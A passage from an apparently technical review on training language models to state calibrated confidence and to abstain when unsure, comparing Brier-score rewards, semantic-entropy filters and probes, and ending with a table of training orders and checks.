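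*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same components. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, its reward adds a Brier score on stated confidence to the usual reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence trained this way could replace the estimator in TAPS.

A well-calibrated report may not make a good filter. A model that gets 40% of questions right and states 40% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score also rewards separation, but the model can achieve it only if it finds a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Models without special training are not very good at judging their own answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked the starting models whether each answer was true and filtered on the reply, 75% of the withheld answers were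 wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy at the same coverage. Training may close that gap, so a developer should compare the trained reports with a probe or semantic entropy at matched coverage before relying on them.

### Which order to try

The best order depends mainly on whether the developer needs to adjust coverage later and on how often the model is right when it has to answer. None of these papers compares all the orders on one model, and the models they test have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the table is a guide to what to try first. Developers still need to do a short pilot run with the checks in the last column.

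| Goal | Starting success rate | Adjustable coverage? | Order to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve users who tolerate different error rates | High enough for right answers to appear in most groups | Yes | Answers only, then a filter or trained confidence reports | Risk at each coverage, with the estimator refitted |
| Have the model itself say "I don't know" | Below the answering threshold | No | Answers first, with some reward for abstaining, then abstention | The model still samples abstentions before the switch |
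| Have the model itself say "I don't know" | Above the answering threshold | No | A three-way reward from the start | Coverage on easy questions stays high |
| Penalise errors heavily | Below the strict reward's threshold but rising | No | A lenient reward, then the strict one | Success on fresh questions exceeds the strict threshold before the switch |
| Teach abstention to a model that almost never abstains | Any | No | A small share of refusal examples, then a three-way reward | Accuracy when the model has to answer has not fallen |
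| Avoid errors on facts that the model hardly ever gets right | Near zero | Yes | A filter on the untrained model | The filter keeps the few right answers |
| Avoid errors on facts that the model hardly ever gets right | Near zero | No | Refusal examples, mixed with questions that the model can answer | Refusals do not spread to those questions |
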